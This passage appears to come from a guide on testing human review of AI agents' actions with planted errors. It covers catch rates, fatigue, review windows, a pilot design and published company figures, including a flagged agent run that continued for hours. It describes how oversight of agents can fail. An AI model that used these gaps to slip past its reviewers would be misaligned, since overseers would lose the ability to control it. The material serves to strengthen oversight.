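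Even good planted errors probably make reviewers look better than they are. At the airport, screeners found 79% of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through, a lower rate than for the projected images. Screeners who did well on one test tended to do well on the other, so the projected images were still useful for comparing screeners. Planted errors in agents' work are also better for comparing two review schedules than for estimating how many real errors get through.

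A team also needs far more data to rank individual reviewers than to test a schedule. At the airport, each screener had to see an average of 214 planted images in half a year for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, meaning that real differences between screeners accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. Buser and colleagues recommend at least that level if a low score has consequences for the screener. Few code reviewers will see 214 planted errors in six months, so a manager should not discipline anyone over a few misses.

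### Warning signs between tests

The team can watch for signs of trouble in its ordinary records, but each sign has an innocent explanation too.

| Sign | Possible failure | Other explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every action is approved | Reviewers click through | The agent is usually right | Catch rate on planted errors |
| Reviews are shorter than the reading time | Reviewers skim | They read the plan earlier, or read the code in a program without a timer | Where they read it, and catch rate in short reviews |
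| Catch rate falls during a session | Reviewers tire | Harder actions arrive later | Planted errors at random points in the session |
| Windows expire unread | There are too few reviewers, or they avoid hard actions | The user no longer needs the action | Waiting times by type of action |
| Errors turn up in approved actions | Reviewers missed them | The requirements changed, or people started looking harder | Errors per 1,000 approvals, and the review record for each |

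The approval rate is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong and the team reviews 200. On average, reviewers who catch every error will approve 198, those who catch 35% will approve just over 199, and those who read nothing will approve all 200. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that, for AI systems that do research, a record of accept and reject decisions can't show whether reviewers really checked the work.

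Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrules a fallible machine isn't reviewing. That is reasonable over thousands of actions. But a machine that is wrong 1% of the time has a 13% chance of making no errors in 200 actions, in which case a perfect reviewer would approve them all.

Performance can decline early in a session. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from an aviation security research centre, reports that airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes. The EU limits screening sessions to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time. A team that sets its own limit should check it against catch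 rates, but small samples are a problem here too. If reviewers caught 9 of 20 errors in the first half of their sessions and 5 of 20 in the second, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Asking reviewers how sure they are can't replace planting errors, because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident while missing silent defects.

### When to change the window, the workload or the reviewer

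A longer window makes sense if reviewers use the time they have, catch more when they have longer, and prevent enough extra loss to justify the delay. A low catch rate alone doesn't justify one. If τ for upgrades turns out to be 35 minutes instead of 20, the allocation formula with λ at $10 a minute cuts their review time from about 14 minutes to about five, because the minutes prevent more loss elsewhere. Five minutes would catch only 13% of the errors, so the team should make upgrades easier to check or hold them back. But if the team can pay for more review at $2 a minute, the formula gives each upgrade about an hour.

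The team can shorten a review if the last part of it finds almost nothing. Suppose reviewers caught 31 of the 33 migration errors they found within the first 25 minutes. Cutting the review from 45 minutes to 25 would free 20 minutes and lower the catch rate from 83% to about 78%. Shortening the window as well would make the action happen sooner only if it has to wait for the window to end. If the action goes ahead as soon as the reviewer approves it, a long window causes little delay.

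Reviewers need fewer requests rather than longer windows if they do well early in a session and badly later, or if they leave much of their time unused but catch the errors when told to look for them. If reviewers catch the expected share of errors in the actions they open, but many windows expire before anyone opens the action, the team needs another qualified reviewer or less work from the agent.

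The team should stop relying on human review for a class of actions if qualified people still fall clearly below the minimum catch rate when they have enough time and have been warned to look for errors. It should also stop if a decision has to come faster than anyone can review it. Ghanem recommends that an accountable person instead set limits in advance. Within those limits, the agent may take reversible actions, and people check a sample afterwards. The agent cannot take urgent actions outside those limits. For example, a security agent might be allowed to block a suspicious internet address for an hour by itself, but not to delete a customer's account.

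Ghanem also argues that when there are a great many well-limited actions, reviewers catch more errors by checking a sample than by approving each one. This is plausible given how people respond to long runs of harmless requests, but Ghanem inferred it from earlier research on complacency and did not test it. Before a team removes the approval step, it can plant errors under both arrangements and compare how many its reviewers catch.

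It is best to change one thing at a time and then repeat the test with new errors. At the airport, screeners' detection of projected images rose over four years, perhaps partly because they had seen the same images before. A new version of the agent also needs a new test, since it may make different mistakes.

### A six-week pilot of two windows

Suppose the team wants to know whether upgrades need a longer window. The window starts when a reviewer opens the upgrade. Reviewers can spend half of each hour on reviews, so a 30-minute window allows 15 minutes of review and a 60-minute window allows 30. If τ is 35 minutes, doubling the review time should raise the catch rate from 35% to 58%. If reviewers stop after nine minutes with either window, the longer one should make no difference.

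Four reviewers each see eight planted errors a week for six weeks, or 192 in total. The team prepares 96 errors and uses each one twice, once with each window and with a different reviewer each time, so the errors are equally hard in both groups. For each error, software randomly decides which reviewer gets which window. It also assigns windows at random to ordinary upgrades, so that reviewers can't tell from the length whether an error was planted. Reviewers who use their full time spend three hours a week on planted errors.

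Before the pilot starts, the team defines the main outcome as the share of planted errors that reviewers identify before the window closes. Rejecting an upgrade for an unrelated reason doesn't count, and neither does letting the window expire. The team counts each error under the window that the software assigned, even if the reviewer left early. It also sets the end date in advance so that nobody can stop the pilot early after a week of good results.

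*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment on AI-assisted social science in which three expert raters judged work without knowing which arrangement had produced it. In the upgrade pilot, the reviewers will know the window, but the person who decides whether a comment identifies the fault similarly should not. The experiment also counted a refusal to publish flawed work as a success for oversight rather than a failed run, and rejecting an upgrade with a planted error is likewise a success in the pilot.

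With 96 errors in each group, the pilot has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 35% to 55%. With 40 in each group, the chance would be about 43%. For the same 80% chance of detecting a rise of only ten points, each group would need about 376 errors. These figures assume the reviews are independent, which is optimistic with only four reviewers.

Suppose the reviewers catch 34 of the 96 errors with the short window and 53 with the long one. The gain is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34. For upgrades with an expected loss of $400, a 20-point gain prevents about $80 of loss per upgrade. If the longer review takes 15 extra minutes, it prevents about $5 of loss per extra minute. That is worthwhile if reviewer time costs $2 a minute, but not if it takes time from actions where another minute would prevent $10 of loss. The team should also check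 whether false alarms increased and whether other actions waited longer.

### What organisations measure and publish

Recent surveys agree that having an approval step is not enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental workload and how well the system recovers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also considers whether the overseer's interventions work. This matters because a reviewer may spot a bad command and still be unable to stop it.

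*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests measuring how long an error goes undetected and which of its effects nobody reverses. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A team choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review each needs as well as how often each succeeds without help.

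Few organisations seem to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in its field. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures.

For companies that use agents to develop their own AI, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes reporting the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers, and the time from an agent's action to the fix. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Clinical laboratories, for example, have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

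Anthropic reports that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50. OpenAI reported an incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A team that recorded only the time to first review would have missed most of that delay.

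Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how many errors the companies' own reviewers catch. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The closest published figure is the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, a different group from the staff who review flagged transcripts.
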